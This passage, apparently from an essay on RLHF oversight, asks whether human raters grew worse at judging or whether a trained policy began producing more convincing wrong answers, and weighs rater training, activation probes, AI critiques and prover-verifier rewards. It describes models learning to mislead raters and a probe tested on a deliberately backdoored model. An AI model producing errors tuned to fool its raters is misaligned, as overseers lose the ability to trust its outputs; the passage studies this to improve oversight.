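| Wrong answers are more convincing | A changed reward, better checking tools, more time |
| Only subtle errors are left | Better tools, more time, more expert raters |
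| Correct answers are hard to follow | A reward for answers that people can check |
| The evidence is where raters don't look | Training raters to look there, or tools that point to it |

The last row shows that training the raters could restore their sensitivity even when only the answers have changed. In Case C, the new answers contained as much evidence of error as the old ones. If the raters learned to give the neglected detail its proper weight, and could check it as reliably as they check the layout, their d′ would return to 1.41. So it is worth finding out what evidence remains in the answers before choosing between training the raters and retraining the model.

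Training people may still achieve little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators tried to distinguish GPT-3's text from text written by people. Training with examples led them to pay more attention to content and to expect more of the machine, but it didn't significantly raise their accuracy across all three kinds of text. They were judging authorship, and the model is now old, so the result is only a reason for caution. The raters in the RLHF study had already gone through practice and screening, and a little more of the same probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

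Tools for catching errors need testing on the kind of answers that lowered measured sensitivity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Such probes had detected flawed programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%, when the programs came from a model that researchers had given a hidden backdoor. On Wen and colleagues' own RLHF policy, the probe did little better than guessing. They also list ways for AI to help raters, such as splitting up the task, writing test cases and criticising answers, but note that researchers had seldom tested these on subtle, misleading errors. The later Google DeepMind experiment, in which critiques kept an AI judge accurate for longer, is encouraging but had no human raters.

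The best evidence for changing the reward comes from the prover-verifier experiment, where people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training went on. However, about half of the gain in accuracy was lost. A developer might reasonably accept that loss if convincing errors were the problem, but it would be a waste if the raters only needed a break.

### Naming the task and the answers

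Someone could also agree that the cause matters but object that "worse at evaluating" is still accurate. On this view, ability is always ability at some task, and the raters' task is to evaluate the current model's answers, which they do less well than they used to.

Raters did do worse after training, which is a reason to name the task they did worse on. A chess player who wins 80% of games at a local club and 20% at an international tournament does worse at the tournament but hasn't become worse at chess. In the same way, "Raters were worse at evaluating the new policy's answers than the old policy's" is accurate. "Raters became worse at evaluating" leaves out the change of policy, and most readers will assume that the policy stayed the same.

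How hard an answer is to judge also depends on who is judging it and under what conditions. Kirchner and colleagues define a policy's solutions as legible to a particular verifier, meaning that the verifier accepts its correct solutions and is not convinced by wrong ones from similar models. A solution that is legible to an expert with an hour can be illegible to a student with 45 seconds. Both "the answers became harder to judge" and "the raters became worse" are therefore incomplete unless the report specifies which answers, which raters and what conditions.
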